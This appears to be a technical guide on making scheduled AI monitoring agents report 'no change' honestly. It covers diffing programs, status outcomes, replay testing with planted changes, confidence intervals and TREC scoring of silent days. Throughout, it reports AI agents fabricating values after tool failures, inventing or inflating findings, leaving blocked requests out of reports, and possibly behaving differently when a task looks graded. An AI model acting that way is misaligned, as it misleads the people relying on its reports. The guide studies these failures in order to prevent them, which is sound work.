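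If the report tracks a number, the threshold for reporting a change should reflect how much that number normally varies. Suppose a company's weekly sales change by a random amount that follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 3%. Over 40 weeks with only this random variation, a 3% threshold would flag about 13 weeks as news, a 6% threshold about two, and a 9% threshold almost none. A higher threshold also hides more real changes, so the choice depends on whether false alarms or missed changes do more harm.

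A threshold on weekly change can also miss a slow drift. Without random variation, sales that grow by 2% a week never cross a 6% threshold, although they are 22% higher after ten weeks. If the agent instead compares each week's sales with the last figure it reported, the increase crosses the threshold in the third week.

### Let a program find the differences

A program can save a copy of each regulator's rule page, download the page again each Monday, and give the agent only the differences, with the full page available for context. If every page loaded and none has changed, the program can send the no-change report without running the model, so the model can't invent anything that week.

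Nous Research, the company behind the Hermes agent, describes a similar arrangement in *Script-Only Cron Jobs*. A script runs on a timer, and the system sends whatever the script prints, without calling a model. If the script prints nothing, the system sends nothing, so the rule-watching script should print a line even in weeks when nothing has changed.

Leaving this comparison to the model is slow. In a May 2026 run that GitHub describes, an agent that looks for design problems in code took 5.5 minutes and used 123,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), mostly to confirm that no relevant file had changed in 24 hours. A program could have checked this in the repository's history almost instantly.

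The agent still has to judge the weeks in which a page changes only trivially, because the program can't. If the pages are identical in 15 of the 40 quiet weeks and the agent keeps its 25% false alarm rate in the other 25, it would send about 6 false reports a year instead of 10.

When a page fails to load, the program should keep the old copy instead of replacing it with the error page. The next comparison then covers both weeks, so a rule posted during the failed week still appears as a difference.

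To keep old findings from being reported as new, the operator needs a list with one entry per finding: the document's reference number, the date the agent first saw it, the date of the report and a one-line description. The program should match findings by reference number, because an agent can easily give an old finding a new headline. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for what its agents may publish, describes a setting that drops posts with identical or nearly identical titles, but it would miss a thoroughly reworded title.

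OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* warns that a recent upgrade removed duplicate suppression from its scheduled checks, so the same update can now reach the user repeatedly. OpenClaw lets each job keep private notes, which the agent can read and edit. The rule-watching agent could store its list of what the reader already knows there, but it might then delete or misdescribe an entry. It is safer for a program to add each entry, and only after the report has been delivered. Otherwise, if delivery fails, the list could include a real change that the reader never saw.

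### Give the agent four possible outcomes

If an agent can only report findings or stay silent, it has no clear way to report that a website was down. The rule-watching agent needs four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Change found | A difference meets the threshold | The document, its date, the old and new wording |
| Looked and found none | The agent read the source in full and no difference meets the threshold | The source and the period covered |
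| Source could not be read | The page was missing, blocked, cut off or out of date | The source, the problem and the date of the last successful read |
| Work incomplete | The agent ran out of time or money, or a tool crashed | What it finished and what remains |

Several of these outcomes can apply in the same week. One regulator may have changed a rule while another's site was down, and a single label would leave out one of those facts. The agent should choose an outcome for each source, and a program should then work out the overall result, allowing "no change" only if every source has the outcome "looked and found none".

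### Agents report failures honestly when they can see them

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. Its 1,024 questions covered fictional internal systems in 16 areas, such as banking, flights and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. The model had to call the tool, but every call, including retries, returned the same unusable result, so the honest answer was always that the lookup had failed.

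A second model labeled the answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it withheld the value and blamed an invented policy or limitation. The main analysis uses 688 of the questions. The other 336 went beyond the tool's stated purpose, so an answer such as "I can't look that up" could be true.

The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest answers in 10.2% of cases with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with an instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks, the rate ranged from 12.1% to 24.7%. Nearly all the dishonest answers gave a value, and very few invented a reason for withholding one. The researchers also examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool failed.

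The rate depended mostly on whether the tool marked its result as an error. These are the figures for the prompt with the 14.1% rate:

| What the tool returned | Marked as | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| Result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Result without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired value | OK | 18.6% |
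| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

The overall rate of 14.1% averages eight equally common failure types, six of which looked like successes. An operator whose tools usually return clear errors should see a lower rate. The label "dishonest" also covers answers that just repeat the unusable content, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", which would fool few readers. Some of the 45.3% for redacted values may be such answers.

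The results suggest fixing the tool before the prompt. A regulator's site may return a login page or an old cached copy that loads normally, and a monitoring agent could mistake either for an unchanged rule page. The download tool can check for the page's usual title and a recent date, and return an error if either is missing. Sethi and colleagues propose turning such failures into errors as future work, but have not tested it.

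Of the prompt changes tested, the most successful was a short instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before the answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the answers that changed, 92 became honest and one became dishonest. Telling the model to verify the result, without naming a failure state, left the rate at 4.5% when the new instruction replaced the old one and 6.5% when it followed the old one.

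Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named state it can choose instead of answering. That is plausible, but the successful instruction also listed the forms an unusable result can take, such as a null or unreadable text, and the list may deserve some of the credit. The instruction helped less when they added it to the frameworks' longer prompts:

| Prompt | Dishonest answers before | Dishonest answers after |
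|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| CrewAI (on 8 of the 16 areas) | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

A program can also use the status line. At least 99.6% of answers marked FAILED reported the failure honestly, whereas 46% to 49% of answers that omitted the line contained a fabrication. A program that receives a report without a status line should therefore treat the run as failed.

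The models tested are old, and current ones may do much better. Three models besides the main one, all small or openly available, showed the same pattern under the prompts the researchers compared, and the smaller ones had higher rates. The judge came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked its labels on only 30 answers. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so these rates also don't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data, which in a weekly report would mean a missed change.

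An operator shouldn't copy the instruction word for word into a monitoring prompt. It has the model choose FAILED when a tool returns an empty result, which made sense when every account had a balance. But a search for new rules often correctly returns nothing, so the rule-watching agent would mark many of its 40 quiet weeks as failures. Its version of the instruction should reserve FAILED for a page that didn't load fully or wasn't the rule page, and count zero new rules as a successful read.

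### Account for every source

If 12 sources are required, the report needs 12 statuses, for example 1 changed, 9 unchanged and 2 unread. A program should reject a report with only 11. It should also check the statuses against the coverage record rather than trust the agent.

Each source also needs its own rules. Suppose the agent looks back seven days, and further only if it has found fewer than three items in total. Three items from one prolific regulator would then keep the window at seven days for all the others. The agent would leave out a rule that another regulator had backdated by ten days, and the report wouldn't show the omission.

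### Remove demands for findings

Prompts that presuppose a finding can raise the false alarm rate, so the template shouldn't require findings. "Three key developments" should become "every change that meets the threshold". Headings such as "highlights" and "recommended actions" should appear only when the agent has something to put under them.

OpenAI's guide for Codex includes sample prompts with and without an instruction for when there is nothing to report. The prompt for a daily executive briefing on code changes specifies a heading and a short narrative for each stream of work, but not what to write on a day without changes. Under the sample instructions for fixing recent bugs, an agent that finds only unrelated failures should stop and report that "no qualifying bug was detected".

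Minimum lengths cause a similar problem. GitHub lets operators set a minimum for discussion posts to block accidental placeholders such as "test", and its example is 200 characters. That minimum would also block "No rule changes, June 1–7. All three rule pages read in full", which is a good report of about 60 characters. Required fields for the sources and the period would block placeholders without forcing the agent to pad.

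### How GitHub and OpenClaw handle quiet runs

GitHub's agents can't publish anything directly. An agent requests an action by calling an output tool, and a separate job with the necessary permissions carries it out. One of these tools, *noop* (short for "no operation"), is for when the agent has finished and no action is needed. GitHub advises operators to write in the prompt that the agent must call noop in this case and explain why no action is needed. GitHub ignores placeholder messages such as "test" or "todo", because an agent's first call is often just a trial.

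An agent that reports no change doesn't always have to explain why. In *Issue Triage Agent*, a scheduled workflow from the Apache Software Foundation, the noop tool requires a message, which should explain what the agent analyzed and the outcome. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) allows a default message, so an operator who wants a reason should ask for one in the prompt.

Separate tools cover cases where the agent could not do its job. The agent calls *report_missing_data* when it lacks information it needs, and *report_incomplete* when a crash, a missing login or a similar fault stops the work. GitHub treats a *report_incomplete* call as a failure even if the agent exits normally or also calls *noop*.

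According to the GitHub reference, "silence is not treated as an intentional noop", so if an agent calls no output tool, the system files a failure report by default. Apache's *Fix issue triage github action (#13312)* includes prompt text warning agents that failing to call any output tool is the most common cause of failures in this system.

The design still relies on the agent to report accurately. GitHub labels a successful noop run "reported_no_action", which means only that the agent finished and reported no action, not that it did the work. In the May run, the noop message was "No Go or JavaScript source files changed in the last 24 hours". It did not mention that the firewall had blocked 3 of the run's 8 network requests, though these may not have mattered. Operators can also weaken the design. GitHub suggests filtering out report_incomplete failures if they create too much noise,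 but for a weekly rule check this would hide the weeks when the agent could not finish.

OpenClaw's scheduled checks, by contrast, were silent by default. In the original design, called a heartbeat, the agent woke every 30 minutes, read a checklist and replied HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The system removed that token from the start or end of the reply and dropped the message if 300 characters or fewer remained. If an agent wrote "Regulator B's page did not load" and then added HEARTBEAT_OK, the system would have dropped the warning. A setting called showOk made the quiet replies visible.

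OpenClaw has since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. A job with nothing to report now replies NO_REPLY or records a "no_change" result, and neither sends a message. Errors are still recorded as failures. According to OpenClaw, the job's history separately records whether the job ran, whether its result reached the user, and whether it completed the whole request. Anyone who reads the history can tell a check that found nothing to report from one that failed.

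### Silence or a visible "no change"

The argument for sending nothing when nothing has changed is that readers have limited attention. GitHub argues that people start trusting scheduled jobs again when the jobs notify them only about actual changes. OpenAI's Codex automatically archives runs that have nothing to report. The argument is strongest for frequent checks. An agent that checks every 30 minutes and always sends a message would send 48 a day, and a reader would soon ignore them all, including any that reported an important change.

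The rule-watching agent would send only 40 no-change messages a year, and without them its reader can't tell a quiet month from a dead agent. If real changes fall at random in 12 of 52 weeks, the chance that a perfect agent has nothing to report for $n$ weeks in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{40}{52}\right)^{n}$$

This falls below 5% only at $n = 12$. A reader who waited that long to suspect that the agent had stopped running would already have missed about three changes. This can easily happen in Codex, because its project-based tasks run only while the app is open. If the user's laptop is off on Monday, the inbox looks just as it does after a quiet week.

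Other systems send a signal because nothing is happening. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken sends its data subscribers a short message whenever a connection has carried no other traffic for about a second, according to Kraken's *Heartbeat*. Subscribers can then tell a quiet market from a broken connection.

An operator who prefers silence can have another system monitor the agent, such as Sentry, which tracks whether scheduled jobs check in on time. But its alerts can stop too. Sentry's *Troubleshooting* says that the company emails the user after a monitor has been broken for 14 days and may mute the monitor after another 14. A check-in also shows only that the job ran. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the documentation for recurring prompts in Hermes, warns that the run count doesn't prove that the model answered or that a message was sent.

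Readers often don't see the records that would show whether a scheduled job is working. OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting* lists eight commands for finding out what such a job is doing. An engineer may run them after noticing a problem, but a compliance officer who expects no email won't.

For a weekly report, a visible one-line "no change" is usually worth the reader's time. For frequent checks, the agent can skip the individual "no change" messages and send a weekly total, such as "336 checks, 334 complete, 2 failed". In both cases, failures need their own messages with a distinct subject line, because few people still read "no change" messages closely after receiving dozens of them.

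### A bad prompt and a corrected one

GitHub's sample status agent, which has to find highlights every day, must also make its posts "engaging", according to the instructions in Serverworks' *GitHub Agentic Workflows を試してみた*. A similar prompt for the rule-watching agent might read:

> Every Monday, review the regulators' websites and write an engaging update for the compliance team. Include three key developments, what they mean for us and recommended next steps. Write at least 300 words.

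In a quiet week, an agent can follow this prompt only by inventing, inflating or recycling something. The corrected version assumes that a program has already downloaded the pages and compared them:

> Check whether anything changed this week in what our company must do. You have four files: the list of required sources, the current pages, the differences from the last successful read, and the findings we have already reported.
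>
> Count something as a change only if a published rule or official guidance adds, removes or alters something we must do, or the date by which we must do it. Speeches, press releases, proposals and corrected typos do not count. Leave out findings we have already reported unless their content has changed since.
>
> Begin with one line for each required source, giving its name and one status:
>
> - CHANGE: at least one difference counts.
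> - NO CHANGE: you have the full page, and it has no differences or none that count.
> - NOT READ: the page is missing, cut off, out of date or not the rule page. State the problem.
> - INCOMPLETE: you did not finish checking. List what remains.
>
> If a source has both a change and unfinished work, mark it INCOMPLETE and still describe the change.
>
> For each change, give the document's reference number and date, quote the new wording and any old wording it replaces, and explain what we must do differently. If there are no changes, stop after the status lines. A report with only NO CHANGE lines is complete and successful.

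A program would check the status lines against the list of sources and the coverage record, then add the dates. In a quiet week, the compliance team would receive:

> No change, June 1–7. 3 of 3 rule pages read.
>
> Regulator A: NO CHANGE
>
> Regulator B: NO CHANGE
>
> Regulator C: NO CHANGE

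## Testing an agent on periods when nothing changed

A corrected prompt may reduce false reports of change, or it may just make the agent write "no change" more often, including in weeks when a rule did change. An operator can find out which by running the agent on past weeks for which the right answer is known. A *quiet-period replay* runs the agent on material known to contain no change since the last report. A *planted change* is one that the tester adds to the material to see whether the agent reports it.

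For the rule-watching agent, a small team could run the test like this:

1. Collect 60 past quiet weeks, with the saved pages from each week and from the week before.
2. Copy 30 of those weeks and plant one change in each copy.
3. Set the agent's clock and memory to the week in question, keep its normal prompt and tools, and block its reports from reaching readers.
4. Run each week once, in random order. Separately, run a few sequences of consecutive weeks in which the agent keeps its own earlier reports.
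5. Have people who don't know which weeks were quiet check every item of news against the pages.
6. Calculate the false alarm rate and the share of planted changes caught, and compare both with limits set before the test.

No known study has run this whole test on a recurring report, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

### What models report when two inputs are identical

The simplest way to create a quiet period is to give the agent the same saved page as both last week's version and this week's. Any change it reports is then false, and nobody has to judge whether the week was quiet.

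Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSpot*, did this with screenshots of web pages. They made 500 pairs by rendering the same page twice, and another 3,900 pairs by altering one visual property of one element, such as the thickness of its text. They then asked 13 models to list the differences in each pair. These are six of the results:

| Model | Real changes identified | Identical pairs with an invented difference |
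|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.2% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost never invented a difference between identical inputs, even though the request to list differences implied that there were some. This is some evidence that a strong model can resist a leading prompt when the two inputs match exactly. InternVL3.5 never invented a difference between identical inputs, largely because it reported almost nothing on any pair.

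In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave models two copies of the same answer and asked which was better. Two open models called all 102 pairs a tie, while a third, gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner in 2 of 102. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts a tie but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between two blank texts. A monitoring agent can receive a blank page when a download fails, so the test should include a few blank pages and score them separately.

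*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tests for the opposite error, missing a real change. Every pair of images in it differs, yet three small open models chose "no difference" in 51% to 81% of the questions about subtle properties such as texture and noise. Detecting both missed changes and false alarms requires testing with both changed and identical pairs.

The quiet half of the test also shouldn't consist only of identical snapshots, because they are too easy. In the setup recommended earlier, a program handles identical pages, so they never reach the model. A few replays of identical snapshots are enough to check that program. The rest should be real quiet weeks, which still contain speeches and typo fixes.

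### Choosing quiet weeks and planting changes

The test copies a quiet week and plants a change in the copy, following a design from research on describing images. The dataset in *Robust Change Captioning* (2019) pairs each "before" picture with two "after" pictures. One contains only distractions, such as a shifted camera, and the other also contains a real change. If the rule-watching agent reports news in both versions of a week, it is probably reacting to the typo fixes. Satellite image datasets also mix changed and unchanged scenes. In LEVIR-CC, half of the 10,077 pairs show no significant change, according to *Towards a multimodal framework for remote sensing image change retrieval and captioning* (2024).

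The planted changes should vary in importance. The team could plant ten major changes, such as a new filing duty, ten moderate ones, such as a deadline moved by a month, and ten slight ones, such as a redefined term that brings one more product under an existing rule. It should grade them by how much they affect the company, not by how much text they alter. In *DiffSpot*, the number of altered pixels had almost no correlation with how often models noticed a given type of change. Legal amendments are typically very small edits inside very long documents, according to *VersionRAG* (2025), so a bold paragraph planted at the top of the page would make the test too easy.

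The quiet weeks need decoys that fall just below the threshold. *VersionRAG* lists trivial edits to legal texts, such as changed whitespace, reformatted citations and renumbered footnotes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) suggests a harder decoy. In its experiment, models had to judge whether the internet standards cited in an answer were still in force. Newer documents had replaced some of these standards and only updated others. When the models could read both texts, they mostly told the two cases apart, but every update they wrongly flagged as a replacement had nearly the same title as the older document. A good decoy for the rule-watching agent is therefore a new guidance note whose title closely resembles that of a rule it doesn't replace.

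The same experiment showed that an incomplete record can hide a real change. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but only 1 of 24 when it also had a record of replacements that lacked the relevant entry. An agent given a list of differences may rely on it in the same way. To test for this, the team could leave the change out of that list in a few of the planted weeks but keep it in the full page.

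The other planted changes should go through the agent's normal pipeline. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that keep online services running, and introduced many of the faults as plausible code changes that passed the automated checks and went out through the usual release process. The rule-watching team can put its altered pages on a private copy of the regulator's site, so that the download and comparison programs run as they would on a Monday. It should plant only one change per week. In *SRE-Marathon*, where faults overlapped, between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one fault.

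*NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides data for testing an agent that watches the news. Journalists labeled more than 9,200 pairs of sentences from successive versions of articles, recording whether each edit changed the facts, the style or the background. The researchers also labeled 4 million revision histories automatically, but those labels contain too many errors to determine when nothing changed.

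A few replays should withhold last week's copy of a page. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), a trained radiology model reported "no significant interval change" in a patient's lungs although it had no earlier scan. The rule-watching agent fails such a replay if it writes NO CHANGE, because it has nothing to compare the page with.

### Running several weeks in sequence

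A single replay gives the agent a correct history, but in real use it works from its own earlier reports, which may be wrong. If it reports a typo fix as "Regulator revises guidance", the next week it might report that the revision is "continuing", with its own report as the only evidence. The prompt in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) is meant to prevent this in an agent that tracks intensive-care patients. It describes an earlier summary as "an interpretation, not a new measurement" and forbids giving old observations a new timestamp.

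To measure how errors carry over from one report to the next, the team can run the agent on the same six quiet weeks twice, once from a correct history and once with an inflated report added at the start. If the second run regularly produces more false items across several sets of weeks, errors are carrying over.

A long quiet stretch might also change what the agent counts as news. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found this effect in people. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to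 be consistent. It also appeared when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed studies were ethical. A person who checks regulators' websites through a quiet year might likewise start to treat reworded guidance as a rule change.

People don't always react this way. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, participants who learned after each answer whether they were right became more cautious when disease was rare. Without that feedback, the effect Levari and colleagues found was weak and not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes feedback as a factor that can reverse the direction of the effect. Most scheduled agents get no such feedback.

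No known study has repeated the experiment on a language model, and the two closest results suggest the opposite. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a tiny neural network, far simpler than a language model, on a similar task in which one category became rare. The network then favored the common category and recognized only 61% of the rare items.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 language models on yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the next one in the same direction by about five percentage points, and by more when the model was unsure. Levari's effect would have done the opposite, making borderline code look better after a run of bad code. The shift is small, and it nearly disappears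 under the least favorable assumption about the roughly 7% of responses that were unreadable.

If this applies to reporting agents, a long run of "no change" reports in the agent's memory would make it miss changes rather than invent them. The team can test both possibilities by placing the same borderline item, and the same real change, after ten quiet weeks and after ten busy ones. Temkit's remedy is to start a fresh conversation for every item. A scheduled agent may already do that, but old reports it reads from memory could still influence it.

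### Scoring the reports

The scorers should receive the reports in random order, without labels. For each item presented as news, they record whether it is sound, invented, inflated or repeated from an earlier report. A real event that falls below the threshold counts as inflated. Separate counts are useful because the remedies differ. Invented items may come from a broken data feed, inflated ones from a vague threshold, and repeated ones from a faulty list of past findings. A quiet week with three false items counts as one false alarm in the false alarm rate.

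In a week with a planted change, the agent gets credit only if its report identifies that change. If it flags the right page because of a corrected typo, it has missed the planted change and also raised a false item. Shah and colleagues scored their models' findings by the stated reason to avoid giving credit in cases like this.

A model can do some of this scoring. Three people reviewed 477 verdicts by the model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge, and the majority agreed with 97.1% of them. But that judge only had to match an answer against one known change. Deciding whether a report overstates something is harder, and 90 short reports are few enough for people to check them all.

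### How many replays are enough

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If an agent raises no false alarms in $n$ independent quiet replays, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent gets through $n$ replayed quiet weeks without a false alarm, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is the rate at which it would do so only 5% of the time. For 30 replays the limit is about 10%, which would mean four false reports in the rule-watching agent's 40 quiet weeks a year. For 60 replays it is about 5%, or two false reports. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 replays. Usami and colleagues' 102 ties out of 102 correspond to a limit of 2.9%.

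When the agent makes some errors, the team can use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for proportions near 0% or 100%. With an observed share $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

An agent that catches 27 of 30 planted changes has a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 97%. The intervals for each level of importance are much wider because each level has only ten changes, so the team should treat those results as tentative.

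These formulas require independent periods, and repeated runs on one snapshot are not independent. Suppose one quiet week in ten contains a reworded page that always causes a false alarm. Thirty runs on a single week without such a page would miss the problem, while runs on 30 different weeks would have a 96% chance of revealing it. Repeated runs measure how much the agent's answers vary on one week, but not how it handles other weeks. Llama-3.1-8B's 80 errors on blank inputs came from two distinct prompts, so they are closer to two observations than to 80.

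A standard correction estimates how much repeated runs are worth. If the team runs each of $k$ weeks $m$ times, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same week, the effective number of periods is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

Ten weeks with six runs each make 60 runs, but if runs from the same week have a correlation of 0.9, they provide about as much information as 11 independent runs. Even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could then be as high as about 24%, rather than the 5% limit for 60 independent runs. Temkit used this correction to reduce 8,387 measurements on 63 test items to about 870. Weeks in a sequence are also related, because each report depends on the one before it. The team should exclude these sequences from the main rates and use them to look for errors that carry over from one report to the next.

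### A worked example

Before the test, the compliance team decides that the agent may send reports without a person checking them only if the upper end of the interval for false alarms is below 10% and the lower end of the interval for catches is above 70%.

In the first test, the agent reports false news in 4 of 60 quiet weeks. Three of these items are inflated, one is repeated and none is invented. The agent catches all ten major changes, nine of the moderate ones and eight of the slight ones.

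| | First test | Second test | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet weeks with false news | 4 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| False alarm rate (95% confidence) | 6.7% (3% to 16%) | 1.7% (0.3% to 9%) | 0% (up to 5%) |
| Planted changes caught | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Catch rate (95% confidence) | 90% (74% to 97%) | 87% (70.3% to 95%) | 0% (up to 10%) |
| Decision | Keep a person checking | Send directly | Reject |

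In a year with 40 quiet weeks and 12 changes, the agent would send about 2.7 false reports and 10.8 true ones at the measured rates, so 20% would be false. If both rates were at the unfavorable ends of their intervals, 42% would be false. The agent fails the condition on false alarms, so a person keeps checking its reports.

The three inflated items all concerned reworded guidance, so the team adds an instruction to the prompt that rewording without a new duty doesn't count. It also repairs the list of past findings. The second test needs 60 new quiet weeks because the team adjusted the prompt to fit the old ones. At 40 quiet weeks a year, the two tests use three years of saved pages, and a team with a shorter archive would have to add quiet weeks from other regulators' pages.

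Planted changes also need retesting, since a stricter prompt can make an agent miss real changes. In one of Usami and colleagues' experiments, stricter instructions cut a model's false preferences between equally good answers from 26% to 0%, but also cut the share of slightly better answers it recognized from 94% to 50%. The rule-watching agent misses only one more planted change than before and narrowly passes.

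The last column shows why the test needs both halves. A script that prints "no change" every week does better on the quiet weeks than either version of the agent. Its overall accuracy depends on how many quiet periods the tester included. It is 67% here, but only 11.4% in *DiffSpot*, where few pairs were identical.

### What can spoil the test

A week labeled quiet may contain a real change. If the team had overlooked real changes in 3 of the 60 weeks, an agent that correctly reported them would appear to have a false alarm rate of 5%. Farrag found many such labeling errors in the code-review benchmarks. Maldaner and colleagues found an ambiguous case in their own benchmark, where an agent had to watch for messages about a payment system failing. Some of the background messages described problems with the checkout page, which could reasonably have been the same failure, so the researchers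 replaced them.

Before the test, two people should read the differences for every quiet week. Afterward, the team should recheck each false alarm and a random sample of the weeks in which the agent reported nothing. Rechecking only the false alarms would bias the corrections in the agent's favor.

Planted changes can look artificial. An agent might notice a new duty only because its wording doesn't match the rest of the page, or dismiss it because the regulator's list of recent updates doesn't include it. Real amendments from other years, with dates and cross-references adjusted, are safer than invented ones. A colleague can try to tell planted changes from real ones, and should do no better than chance. The team should confirm that each change reached the saved page. Zhang and colleagues automatically discarded pairs in which the change had no visible effect or had also affected other parts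 of the page.

The model may also recognize the test, for example from a folder called "eval" or a clock that doesn't match the dates on the pages. If agents behave differently when a task looks graded, as nostalgebraist proposed, the measured rates won't apply to live reports. The model's training data may also include what the regulator did next, unless the test uses weeks after that data ends.

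The best way to check the replays against live use is to have a person verify the agent's reports for a while after launch. Ten quiet weeks without a false alarm rule out only underlying false-alarm rates above about 26%, so detecting a modest difference between the replays and live use could take a year or more.

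## Scoring and rewarding honest "no change" reports

Anyone who uses test results to choose or train an agent has to combine them into a score, and so has to decide how much credit to give a correct "no change" report. Researchers who compared news-alert systems a decade ago faced the same decision and tried several approaches.

### How TREC scored silence

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares search systems on shared tasks. From 2015 to 2017, one task was to monitor a live sample of about 1% of public tweets for news on topics that people had described in advance. In one version, systems sent up to ten tweets per topic per day as alerts. In the other, they compiled a recurring report in the form of a daily email digest. These systems are far older than today's agents and provide little evidence about them, but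 the scoring problems are the same.

A *silent day* for a topic is a day with no relevant tweets. In *Overview of the TREC-2015 Microblog Track*, Lin, Efron and colleagues mention a topic about terrorist activity on Bastille Day. No such activity had occurred, yet the systems' output for that topic looked no different from their output for the other topics.

The main score in 2015 was *expected latency-discounted gain* (ELG). On a day with relevant tweets, it was the average value of the tweets a system sent. A highly relevant tweet counted 1, a relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant or repeated one 0, and tweets lost value with every minute of delay. Silent days had no relevant tweets, so they needed a separate rule. The official version, *ELG-1*, gave a system 1 for sending nothing on such a day and 0 for sending anything. An alternative, *ELG-0*, gave 0 either way.

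Under ELG-1, a system that never sends anything gets a score equal to the share of silent days. In 2015, 126 of 510 topic-days were silent, so this score was 0.2471, which was higher than the scores of 23 of the 37 alert systems. The digests did worse. The counts below use the all-or-nothing rule for all three years, although the later scores left out the penalty for delay.

| Year | Score for sending nothing | Alert systems that beat it | Digest systems that beat it |
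|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.2471 | 13 of 37 | 3 of 42 |
| 2016 | 0.2339 | 16 of 41 | 10 of 40 |
| 2017 | 0.1765 | 32 of 41 | 22 of 40 |

*The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives the reasons for both rules. Alerts interrupt people, so a system should earn some credit if it can "shut up" when there is nothing to send. But a user who receives nothing can't tell whether there was anything to send, so has no basis for rewarding the silence. The assessors knew only because they had judged tweets collected from all the systems. ELG-1 also makes a system hard to tune, because a single tweet turns a perfect score into zero. The two scores showed no discernible relationship across the 2015 entries, and without a study of real users, Tan and colleagues could not say which was closer to what people wanted.

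The organizers later abandoned ELG-0. Lin, Mohammed and colleagues explain in *Overview of the TREC 2017 Real-Time Summarization Track* that under this rule "it never hurts to submit tweets" on a silent day, and that scores tracked the number of tweets sent more than their quality. Developers tune their systems to the score, and ELG-0 gives them no reason to keep a system quiet, even though the argument for it correctly describes what one user can see.

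### Softer penalties and their side effects

To make tuning easier, the organizers made a proportional rule the main one in 2017. On a silent day, a system lost a tenth of a point for each tweet, up to the daily limit of ten. They also reported a score called *gain minus pain*, which subtracts irrelevant tweets from useful ones:

$$\alpha\,G - (1-\alpha)\,P$$

Here $G$ is the total value of the useful tweets, $P$ is the number of irrelevant ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On a silent day, the four rules pay as follows:

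| Rule | Sends nothing | Sends one tweet | Sends ten tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing (ELG-1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for silence (ELG-0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gain minus pain, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |

The proportional rule is too lenient for a weekly report, because a report with one invented finding would still earn 90% of full marks. In the 2017 results, the winning alert system scored 0.3630 under the proportional rule but only 0.2088 under the all-or-nothing rule. The two rules differ only on silent days, and by at most 0.9 points per day. Over 776 topic-days, a gap that large means the winner sent something on at least 133 silent days. A system that sent nothing would have had 137 silent days, so the winner sent something on nearly all of them.

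Gain minus pain gives the opposite result. The organizers tried three values of $\alpha$, from 0.33 to 0.66, in 2016 and 2017. Every alert system scored below zero at all three values in both years, so a system that did nothing would have come first each time. In *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track*, Lin, Roegiest and colleagues had called doing nothing "surprisingly competitive" under their main score.

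### Systems built to detect silent days

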